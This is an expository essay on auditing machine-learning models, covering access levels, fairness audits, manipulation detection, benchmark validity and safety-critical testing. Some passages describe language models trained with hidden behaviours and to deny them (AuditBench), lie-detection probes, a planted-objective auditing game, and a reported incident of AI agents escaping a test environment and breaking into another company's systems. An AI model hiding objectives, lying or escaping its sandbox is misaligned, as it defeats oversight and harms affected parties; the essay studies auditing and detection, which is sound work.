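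The two positions are closer than they sound. Cen and Alur say black-box access isn't always sufficient, and Casper and colleagues say access should rise with the level of scrutiny. They differ mainly on the default. Casper and colleagues treat deeper access as part of a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur want a specific reason for it, partly because an auditor can't tailor a test to every model's internals. For the leading AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Casper and colleagues. It expects higher levels of assurance to require access such as weights, activations or further training, along with incident reports, meeting notes and staff interviews.

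### Deeper access without leaks

Companies resist deeper access because a leak could give away a valuable model. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could run the auditor's white-box tools on its own servers without releasing the weights. The developer could also invite auditors to work on site under confidentiality agreements, much as nuclear inspectors do. Remote access is harder to arrange because some internal values would let an outsider reconstruct the weights.

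In practice, auditors can get far less access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives an example. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only outside investigators were three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, so they lacked even the access that Cen and Alur consider the minimum.

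### What queries and access add to a fairness audit

Goyal, Cen and colleagues also ran experiments on the dispute. They varied the number of queries, the depth of access, and the size of the probe, a small neural network that they trained to carry out the audit. The probe's size represents the auditor's computing power.

For the fairness audit, they trained 1,650 small classifiers with five input features, one of them a yes-or-no protected attribute. During training, they rewarded or penalised differences between the two groups so that the classifiers would have a wide range of gaps in average predictions. They measured each gap on 10,000 cases. The probe had to estimate a classifier's gap from its answers to between 4 and 100 queries, and was tested on classifiers that weren't used to train it.

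With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. More access, up to all the hidden layers, reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries.

This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The outputs contain all the information needed to measure it, so the auditor mainly needs more of them. The range of query budgets also left plenty of room for improvement, since a plain comparison of acceptance rates with 50 queries per group has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. The result doesn't extend to biases that ordinary prompts fail to bring out, which the steering-vector tests on lending and court decisions targeted.

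A real auditor couldn't copy the method, because training the probe requires more than a thousand similar classifiers with known gaps. Goyal and colleagues intend it for researchers who want to learn which resources matter. Their main charts show the best of 64 runs, chosen on the test data, so a single audit would usually do worse.

### Detecting manipulated answers

In the second experiment, the developer sometimes reported an answer that the model had given to a different input. The probe received one query and one reported answer at a time and classified the answer as genuine or not. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers for this experiment and again tested the probe on ones it hadn't been trained on.

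They measured success by AUROC (also called AUC), where random ranking scores 0.5. When the probe saw only labels, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it had.

The probe detected manipulation better when it had more access to the model. Averaged over all query budgets and probe sizes, AUROC rose by 0.08 when the probe was also given the model's raw score, and by another 0.06 when it was given the hidden layer nearest the output. Adding the middle layer made almost no difference, but adding the layer nearest the input raised AUROC by 0.05, probably because that layer keeps information about the input that later layers have lost. These gains brought the average AUROC to about 0.69, so even with every hidden layer, the probe often ranked an honest answer as more suspicious than a manipulated one. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

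The failure with labels alone does not necessarily apply to every audit. Each classifier had learned its own randomly generated task, so the probe had no information about which answers were plausible. An auditor who knows the right answers to some queries is in a better position.

### Detecting lies

The third experiment used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies. For training, Goyal and colleagues used conversations in which the model was instructed either to tell the truth or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

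| Average AUROC | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

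The value of access varied between models. Using only the text of the reply, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model, so full access had much more room to improve the result on Mistral's model. It was also the only model for which more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A rule about access based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access for another.

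The detectors did far worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. With full access and all the transcripts, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, models facing a possible harmful use chose a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions. The detectors did no better than guessing in that setting, with an AUROC of 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model. On average, extra transcripts made the detectors slightly worse at recognising new kinds of lie, and extra access also made them worse in some settings.

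Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. Llama's results fit this explanation, because AUROC fell least in a game whose instructions can also tell the model to lie. A lie detector is itself a classifier, and this one's excellent test score probably depended on a shortcut. An auditor with white-box access therefore has to audit the detector before relying on its results.

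### Searching for a planted objective

In a 2025 auditing game, teams searched a language model for an objective that its developers had planted. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data found it, while the team that could only query the model did not. This supports giving auditors deeper access, but the evidence is weak because there were only a few teams and they may have differed in skill. The result also doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which an auditor can search without understanding the model's internals.

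In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor, which allowed many more trials. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

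The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. In each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts. Most of the gain came on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gain was modest on models that had learned from example conversations, and it largely disappeared when the developers had also used the stronger method of training models not to confess.

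White-box tools helped on fewer models. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessions. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. One tool, which shifted the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the agent's overall success to 22.3 percent.

These results don't necessarily contradict the auditing game, because they measure what one agent could do with the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, because the agent might hardly use the tool or might fail to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A better investigator might gain more from the same access. The agent also had no training data to search, and being able to search it may have decided the auditing game.

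Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a blinded test with both clean and flawed models. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could only run calculations on the scores that a model returned. Before the test, the researchers checked all 32 models to make sure that a planted flaw didn't change the form of the answers, since a difference in form could have revealed the flaw.

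### Different answers for auditors and users

A company may give auditors different answers than it gives users, in which case the audit describes a system that nobody else encounters. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behaviour in practice, although they also list manipulation as a problem for future work. The guarantee holds only if the auditor's queries reach the same system as everyone else's. This is hard to ensure when the company knows about the audit or provides a special interface for it.

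A revised version of *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) cites researchers who compared TikTok's official data interface with its public one during the 2024 European elections and found significant differences. Such differences don't prove an intent to deceive, because a data interface can be faulty. The researchers could detect these differences only because they had a second source to compare with the official data.

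Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor with a single source can't detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness standard. Such answers can look exactly like those of a fair model, so sending more queries doesn't help. Yan and Zhang's manipulation-proof estimate doesn't help either, because it assumes the deployed model agrees with the answers the auditor received.

### Knowledge that the auditor keeps private

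An auditor can collect cases whose correct labels are already known and count how often the company's answers disagree with them. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, analyse this safeguard. The auditor treats the company as suspect if

(answers that disagree with the labels) / (labelled cases) ≥ τ,

where τ allows for the mistakes of an honest model. The auditor has to keep the labelled cases private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always give answers that look both fair and honest.

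Suppose honest models get 15 percent of the labels wrong, so the auditor sets the threshold τ just above that. A company whose real model gets 10 percent wrong could then change up to about 5 percent of its answers without reaching the threshold. On harder tasks, an auditor has to tolerate more mistakes, which leaves more room for manipulation.

The researchers tested this on US census records, where the models predicted who had a job, and on photographs of celebrities. Without a limit on disagreement, a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, which in most cases was the whole gap. The researchers then set the limit, τ, to the error rate of the best model they could train and increased the number of labelled examples from 100 to 5,000. In three of the four cases they show, a company could still hide some unfairness from an auditor with 5,000 examples. The gap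 it could hide fell to zero only when the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, which is easy enough that the auditor could set a low limit.

Even that result overstates how well the audit works, because with τ set to the error rate of the best model, an honest company with an average model would also look suspect.

The labels also affect what the auditor can detect. If they show no gap between the groups, a company can make its answers look fair without moving them further from the labels, and the safeguard detects nothing. The safeguard works best when the labels differ substantially between groups, because answers that hide the gap must contradict many labels.

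### A second source of answers

The auditor can compare the company's official answers with an independent source, such as what ordinary users see, instead of relying on known labels. The two sources rarely match perfectly. For example, the official interface might record a person's gender while the public one shows only a name, so the auditor has to guess the gender from the name and will sometimes be wrong.

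The 2023 paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues allows for these mistakes. Let q be the share of comparisons that fail to match when the company is honest. If the company alters a share γ of its answers, the expected share of mismatches becomes

γ(1 − q) + (1 − γ)q.

Suppose the auditor makes 127 comparisons and the matching is 94.2 percent accurate, so q is 5.8 percent. An honest company will produce about 7 mismatches on average, with less than a 5 percent chance of 13 or more. If the auditor raises an alarm at 13, they will catch a company that alters 10 percent of its answers about 94 percent of the time, but one that alters 5 percent only a little over half the time.

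In an experiment on US census data, the method detected manipulation 70 percent of the time with 127 comparisons out of 750 queries. The researchers inferred gender from names with 94.2 percent accuracy. A 70 percent detection rate may be enough to deter a company, but 30 percent of manipulated audits would still pass the check.

The auditor has to estimate q from outside evidence, such as a census. If the company supplies the estimate, it can hide its own changes by overstating the number of honest mismatches, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the check then fails. The company must also have no control over the second source. When it has none, the auditor can report unfairness and manipulation separately, which a regulator may want to treat differently.

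### Pooling results from several auditors

When several auditors pool their results, some may work for the audited company and report invented figures. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* proposes a defence against this. In each round, every auditor sends a fixed number of queries and reports only how many people in each group received a positive decision. The others compare each new report with that auditor's earlier ones.

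They measure the difference with

z = (s − mp) / √(mp(1 − p)),

where s is the number of positive decisions among m new queries and p is the rate in the auditor's earlier reports. They run a similar check on the mix of groups, take the largest difference S, ignoring its sign, and give the report a weight of 1/(1 + S)². Suppose an auditor's earlier reports showed a positive rate of 40 percent for one group. A new report of 60 positive decisions in 150 queries fits exactly, so z is 0 and the report keeps its full weight if the other checks also fit. A report of 75 gives a z of 2.5, which reduces the weight to about 8 percent.

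Comparing auditors with their own past results avoids a weakness of simpler defences. The usual defences take the median of the pooled results or a trimmed mean, which is the average after dropping the highest and lowest values. Honest auditors can serve very different populations, so these methods can discard the unusual results that make the pool representative.

The paper tests the methods on a language model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies. Each test had 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones. An estimated gap between men and women counted as fair if it was within 5 percentage points of zero. The model's gap was about 6, 15 or 27 points, so it was unfair in every test.

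| Method | Unfair model passes as fair | Average error in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 15.8 points |
| Trimmed mean | 41% | 9.0 points |
| Median | 24% | 13.5 points |
| Comparison with earlier reports | 3% | 3.4 points |

With the new defence, all the wrong verdicts were about the model with the smallest gap, where an error of just over 1 point is enough to change the verdict. That model passed as fair 9 percent of the time on average, and 20 percent of the time when 19 of the 39 auditors were dishonest. The dishonest auditors in the tests acted separately, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against a coordinated group.

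The defence protects the pool only against dishonest auditors. It assumes that the company can't tell auditors' queries from users' queries and so answers both the same way. If the company can tell them apart and gives auditors misleading answers, honest auditors will report those answers, and pooling their results won't correct them.

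## Whether probing can validate a test score

Even an auditor who gets honest answers to as many queries as they need must still decide what those answers imply about the developer's published score. The same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. Cronbach and Meehl made this point about psychological tests in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

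### Three questions about a score

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply this idea to AI. They distinguish five kinds of validity:

- **Content validity:** the test cases cover everything that the claim covers.
- **External validity:** the result holds in other settings.
- **Criterion validity:** the score agrees with, or predicts, some accepted measure.
- **Construct validity:** the score reflects the abstract quality it is meant to measure, such as reasoning.
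- **Consequential validity:** people who rely on the score make good decisions.

Probing the model cannot settle the last of these, because it depends on what people do with the result. The rest gives someone auditing a classifier three questions to answer, counting simple measurement errors.

| Question | What can go wrong | Probes that help |
|---|---|---|
| Is the score correct for this test? | Wrong labels, leaked test cases | Checking individual answers, writing new cases |
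| Does it carry over to new data? | Different hospitals, cameras or users | New test sets, altered data, results by group |
| Does it measure the ability or fairness it is said to measure? | Shortcuts, missing skills, a poor definition | Removing a cue, contrast sets, paired tests |

### Errors in the score itself

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) cites a finding that about 20 percent of examples across several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. On such examples, the "correct" label is just the majority vote. A model can learn how the majority usually votes and outscore any individual person without understanding the sentences better.

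To find faults in a test, an auditor needs the classifier's answer to each case as well as the total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that some faults, such as questions that test the wrong thing, are visible only in the individual answers. Developers often publish only the total, but an auditor with query access and a copy of the test can run it again to collect the classifier's answers.

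Language models pose a further problem because their training text may include the test questions. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) examines filters meant to detect and discard leaked questions. One filter missed about 14 percent of the leaked questions when set so that it wrongly discarded 10 percent of the clean ones. Suppose 900 of a test's 1,000 questions have leaked, and a model correctly answers every leaked question and 60 percent of the unseen ones. It scores 96 percent. The filter leaves 126 leaked questions and 90 clean ones, on which the model scores 83 percent, still 23 points above its score on unseen questions. The remaining questions may also be unrepresentative of the original test. Writing new questions avoids both problems, but the auditor has to make sure the new test is as hard as the old one.

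### New test sets built by the old procedure

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, then had crowd workers select correctly labelled ones using the original instructions. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

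| Model | Dataset | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | ImageNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| PyramidNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |

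Recht and colleagues split the change in test error into three parts. If R̂ and R are a model's error on the original test set and on the population behind it, and R̂′ and R′ are the same quantities for the new test, then

R̂ − R̂′ = (R̂ − R) + (R − R′) + (R′ − R̂′).

The term R̂ − R captures any advantage developers gained by tuning their models on the original test images. The term R − R′ is the effect of a difference between the two populations, and R′ − R̂′ is sampling error, which is only about 1 point with 10,000 new ImageNet images.

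Tuning doesn't seem to explain the drop either. If it did, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. But each extra point of accuracy on the original test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, so higher-scoring models tended to lose less. Recht and colleagues still can't rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

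That leaves a difference between the populations, and a small change in procedure mattered a great deal. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, each with a different rule for how many workers had to pick an image as an example of its class.

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who picked an image | Average change in accuracy |
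|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set's shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often picked images | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the main result came from a flawed matching rule. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured shares were noisy. They compare the problem to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that came up heads each time, the kept coins match the others in number of heads but are still fair. Similarly, some of the new images scored high by chance with their ten or so workers and were harder to recognise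 than the originals they matched.

With 40 workers per image, the average share was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop. Most of the drop therefore probably came from harder images.

For these models, which date from 2019 or earlier, the ranking carried over to new data much better than the scores did. Someone could have relied on the original test to choose between two classifiers, but not to confirm that one was at least 80 percent accurate.

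### Artificial and natural changes

Many of the probes in earlier sections alter existing inputs. They are easy to run, but they may not predict how a model performs under changes that arise naturally. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) compared the two kinds of change on 204 ImageNet models.

More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness, which removes this advantage:

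ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed one, and β gives the accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ get on the changed test. On the new ImageNet test, for example, Recht and colleagues' results fit the line acc₂ = 1.11 × acc₁ − 20.2. A model with 80 percent on the original test should get 68.6 percent on the new one. If it gets 70.6 percent, its effective robustness is 2 points.

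Robustness to artificial changes was a poor predictor of effective robustness on the new ImageNet test. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as blur, noise and simulated snow, and −0.05 for adversarial perturbations. An auditor therefore can't use robust accuracy to predict how well a model will handle new photographs.

These correlations are limited because hardly any model had much effective robustness on the new test (the best of the accurate models gained 1 to 2 points), and a measure that barely varies can't correlate strongly with anything. It is safer to conclude that the techniques available in 2020 didn't help with this natural change than that artificial tests can never predict natural performance.

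The models that did gain had trained on much larger and more varied datasets, but size alone wasn't enough, since one model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Adversarial training helped with one natural change, the small differences between neighbouring video frames. On one of the two video datasets, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But they started out less accurate, and on the worst frames those built on ResNet-50 were still 8.5 points less accurate on average than the same network with ordinary training.

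Some individual alterations, such as changes in brightness, predicted performance on new natural datasets better than the averages did. Similarly, in the X-ray experiments by Stammel and colleagues, images generated to imitate a particular scanner predicted that scanner's effect better than general blurring did. An artificial test is probably most informative when it copies a change the auditor has reason to expect.

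### Models with the same score that behave differently

If a test score were enough to predict a model's behaviour, two models with the same score would behave alike. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, checked this by training the same model repeatedly and changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting weights.

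They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
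| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but on pixelated images two copies of ResNet-50 could easily differ by 5 points. The small differences in ordinary scores did not reliably predict which copy would do better on the corrupted images. On ObjectNet, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51 percent of the images on average, compared with 25 percent for ordinary images from the same classes.

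The effect was also clear in language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a model that identifies whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. They then tested the versions on sentences in which grammar determines the answer but one of the two candidates is a profession. The correlation between a model's preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

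The evidence from medicine is mixed. The performance of ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, a difference that chance would not easily explain. For ten copies of a skin-disease classifier, the variation in accuracy was consistent with chance on three of the four skin types that D'Amour and colleagues checked, and the evidence that it exceeded chance on the fourth was weak (p = 0.03).

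These results are evidence against relying on the score alone, because the developer's own procedure can't distinguish between the copies. If many models achieve nearly the same score, training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. A copy that handles a new camera well and one that doesn't can have nearly the same score, so the score can't justify concluding that a model will behave well on that camera.

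This problem differs from a shortcut that training rewards. For example, doctors often draw in ink around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a model has to use the ink to get the best possible score. Every copy would then tend to have the same fault, and fixing it could lower the score. When the copies differ at random, a developer can test several and keep the best without losing any accuracy. Those random differences also mean that an audit applies to only one trained model. If the developer trains it again, even with the same code and data, someone needs to repeat the tests.

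### Whether the score measures the right thing

A model can do well on new data without having the ability its developers claim. Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to show how larger claims require more evidence.

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It can answer multiple-choice science questions at this level | The questions cover the subjects, and the result holds for other question formats |
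| It can answer scientific questions in general | The score predicts results on other science exams |
| It can reason | The score rises and falls with other measures of reasoning, and doesn't just reflect memorised facts |

GPQA already has some support for the first, narrow claim, since experts wrote the questions and experts answer them much better than non-experts do. Salaudeen and colleagues found that nobody had tested the last, broad claim by comparing GPQA scores with other reasoning tests or by separating reasoning from memory. GPQA scores can support the narrow claim even if they don't support the broad one.

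Black-box probes, such as contrast sets and tests with part of the input deleted, are most useful for ruling out other explanations for a high test score. If a model passes them, the claim about its ability becomes more plausible, but the model may still be using a shortcut that nobody has tested for.

Probing can't make up for a missing definition. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they measured, or none. Slightly less than half gave no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure. Even with a clear definition, there may be nothing to check the score against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the framework to tests of whether AI agents could escape human control, but leaves out criterion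 validity because there is no accepted measure of the qualities being tested.

Fairness scores have the same weakness. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), Jacobs and Wallach showed that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated target. As in the COMPAS dispute, people have to agree on what fairness means before more queries can help.

### The objection to adversarial test sets

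Some researchers build benchmarks from examples that current models get wrong. *Dynabench* (2021) is a platform for collecting such examples, built because models with "super-human" scores on fixed tests still fail on simple examples. Over several rounds, people try to write new examples that the best available models get wrong, so the test gets harder as the models improve.

Bowman and Dahl object that limiting a test to the cases that one model, the adversary, got wrong changes what the benchmark measures. Another model can do well on such a test just by making different mistakes from the adversary's.

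| Model | Errors in the pool | Errors shared with the adversary | Accuracy on the pool | Accuracy on the filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| Improved version of the adversary | 50 | 50 | 95% | 50% |
| Unrelated model | 100 | 10 | 90% | 90% |

The improved version makes half as many errors as the unrelated model but scores far below it on the filtered test. Bowman and Dahl warn that researchers then have an incentive to build models that are "different without being better". Filtering can also stop the test from covering skills that the adversary has already mastered. Both models took the same test, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that applying the same procedure to two models is not enough to make a comparison valid.

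Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the objection with 18 language models, using each in turn as the adversary. (Bowman is one of the paper's four authors.) Their filtering method works as follows:

1. Train the adversary on a small part of the training data and record its internal representation of every example.
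2. Train many simple classifiers on these representations, each on a different random subset of the training examples.
3. Remove the test examples that most of the simple classifiers get right.
4. Repeat with the remaining examples until few are left to remove.

Filtering with stronger adversaries made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, and none scored above 45 percent after filtering with the strongest adversary. But the ranking of models depended on which adversary did the filtering. In almost every case, a model dropped several places when it was used to filter its own test, and no model rose. The filtered tests also contained more examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so comparisons between models depended heavily on the most doubtful labels.

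Some of the instability is less damaging than it looks because, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge, a few answers can change the order when every model scores between 35 and 45 percent. But chance doesn't explain why the adversary did so consistently badly.

Filtered tests can also become easy very quickly. Taori and colleagues examined ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among stronger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. They cite a similar case in language. When a filtered test called SWAG was published, the best model scored 59 percent. Two months later, a new model scored 86 percent, slightly above a human expert's 85. Part of the difficulty had come from the models used for filtering.

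For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), annotators looked for sentences that fooled the model but that another person would classify correctly. Training on those sentences gave the best results of the time on existing inference tests, so they weren't just oddities of one model. This is good evidence that adversarial collection finds real weaknesses, but it doesn't show that the resulting test ranks models fairly. When Phang and colleagues ran several models on the later rounds of the dataset, the type the annotators had tried to fool scored well below chance, while most others scored near chance.

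Selecting questions doesn't always disturb the ranking of models. *Benchmark^2* (2026) kept about 35 percent of the questions from existing benchmarks, and the ranking stayed close to the original (rank correlation 0.93). But it favoured questions that weaker models rarely got right when stronger ones got them wrong, so the questions it kept already agreed with the ranking. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, used several models to filter its questions and then checked whether those models or related ones had gained an advantage. It found no systematic effect, although it had only three unrelated models for comparison.

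The two sides agree on much of the remedy. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary's own score to judge how hard a test is. Bowman and Dahl accept occasional adversarial competitions in which people try to fool every system and the organisers compare how hard each one is to fool, which treats all the models alike. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, adds that a ranking describes only the cases the benchmark kept, so anyone applying it more widely needs evidence that the selection didn't change the comparison.

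### Estimating an average from targeted cases

Targeted tests have a related problem when an auditor wants to estimate how often a model fails in use. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities, risks, and impacts* distinguishes describing particular cases from drawing inferences about the population they come from. A list of failures describes the cases tested. To infer the population's error rate, the auditor has to know how likely each case was to be included in the test.

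If πᵢ is the probability of selecting case i, N is the size of the population and ℓᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the auditor can estimate the population's error rate by

(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the tested cases. Dividing by πᵢ makes each error count for all the cases it represents.

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays a year, 500 of them with a bedside scanner. The auditor suspects that the classifier does badly on bedside images and tests it on 100 random bedside images and 100 random images from the rest.

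| Kind of image | Images in a year | Tested | Chance of selection | Errors found | Images each error represents | Estimated errors in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 100 | 1 in 95 | 2 | 95 | 190 |
| Bedside | 500 | 100 | 1 in 5 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | | 32 | | 340 |

The classifier got 32 of the 200 tested images wrong, or 16 percent, but the estimated error rate for the hospital is 340 in 10,000, or 3.4 percent. A simple random sample of 200 images would estimate the overall rate about as precisely. But it would contain only about ten bedside images, too few to measure the 30 percent error rate on them.

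Reweighting fails when some cases had no chance of selection. If the auditor had tested only bedside images, reweighting could not recover the error rate on ordinary images. A search that keeps only failures has the same problem, because correct answers can never enter the sample. Reweighting also requires dividing by each case's probability of selection, which is unknown when a person or a language model invents the case.

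Auditors can still let earlier results guide their choices if they record the probability of each selection and give every case some chance of being selected. They can also use an invented failure as a lead and test it on new cases, as Gao and colleagues did with AdaVision.

### Combining tests in safety-critical fields

When errors can injure people, an accurate estimate of the average error rate isn't enough. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends dividing a task into scenarios and rating how much harm an error could do in each. Risk is the probability of an error multiplied by its harm. The report also recommends that developers keep risk below an agreed limit across a range of possible mixtures of scenarios, because nobody can be sure which mixture a system will encounter.

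In the hospital example, suppose an error on a bedside image does ten times as much harm as an error on an ordinary image, because bedside patients are sicker. If an error on an ordinary image counts as 1 unit of harm, ordinary images contribute 1.9 units per 100 X-rays and bedside images contribute 15. If the hospital starts using the bedside scanner for 10 percent of its X-rays, the error rate rises only from 3.4 to 4.8 percent, but the harm per 100 X-rays rises from 16.9 units to 31.8.

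Each kind of testing supplies a different part of this calculation. Random cases from actual use give the error rate under normal conditions and show how common each scenario is. Targeted tests measure performance in rare but dangerous scenarios. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did some of this before deployment in their audit of the hip-fracture detector. They examined patients with abnormal bones separately and checked the threshold on another hospital's images.

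A National Academies report distinguishes reliability (good performance under expected conditions) from robustness to slightly different conditions and resilience to unforeseen ones. It found that machine learning researchers had concentrated on reliability, begun to study robustness, and largely neglected resilience. Researchers also usually test the model alone, while safety depends on the whole system. The report found little in research or engineering standards about how to test such systems once they are in use.

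Monitoring is necessary because both the mix of scenarios and the software can change. The hospital can easily detect a change in its proportion of bedside X-rays, because it can count them without knowing whether the classifier was right. It can then recalculate the risk with the new proportions. Detecting a higher error rate within one kind of image requires the correct answers, which take longer to get in some fields than in others. A driving system can compare its prediction of a pedestrian's path with the actual path within seconds, but a hospital may not learn of a missed fracture until the patient comes back in pain.

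Safety engineers therefore also add safeguards that don't depend on the classifier being right. For example, the hospital could have a radiologist read every bedside X-ray until it has enough confirmed diagnoses to measure the classifier's error rate on those X-rays.
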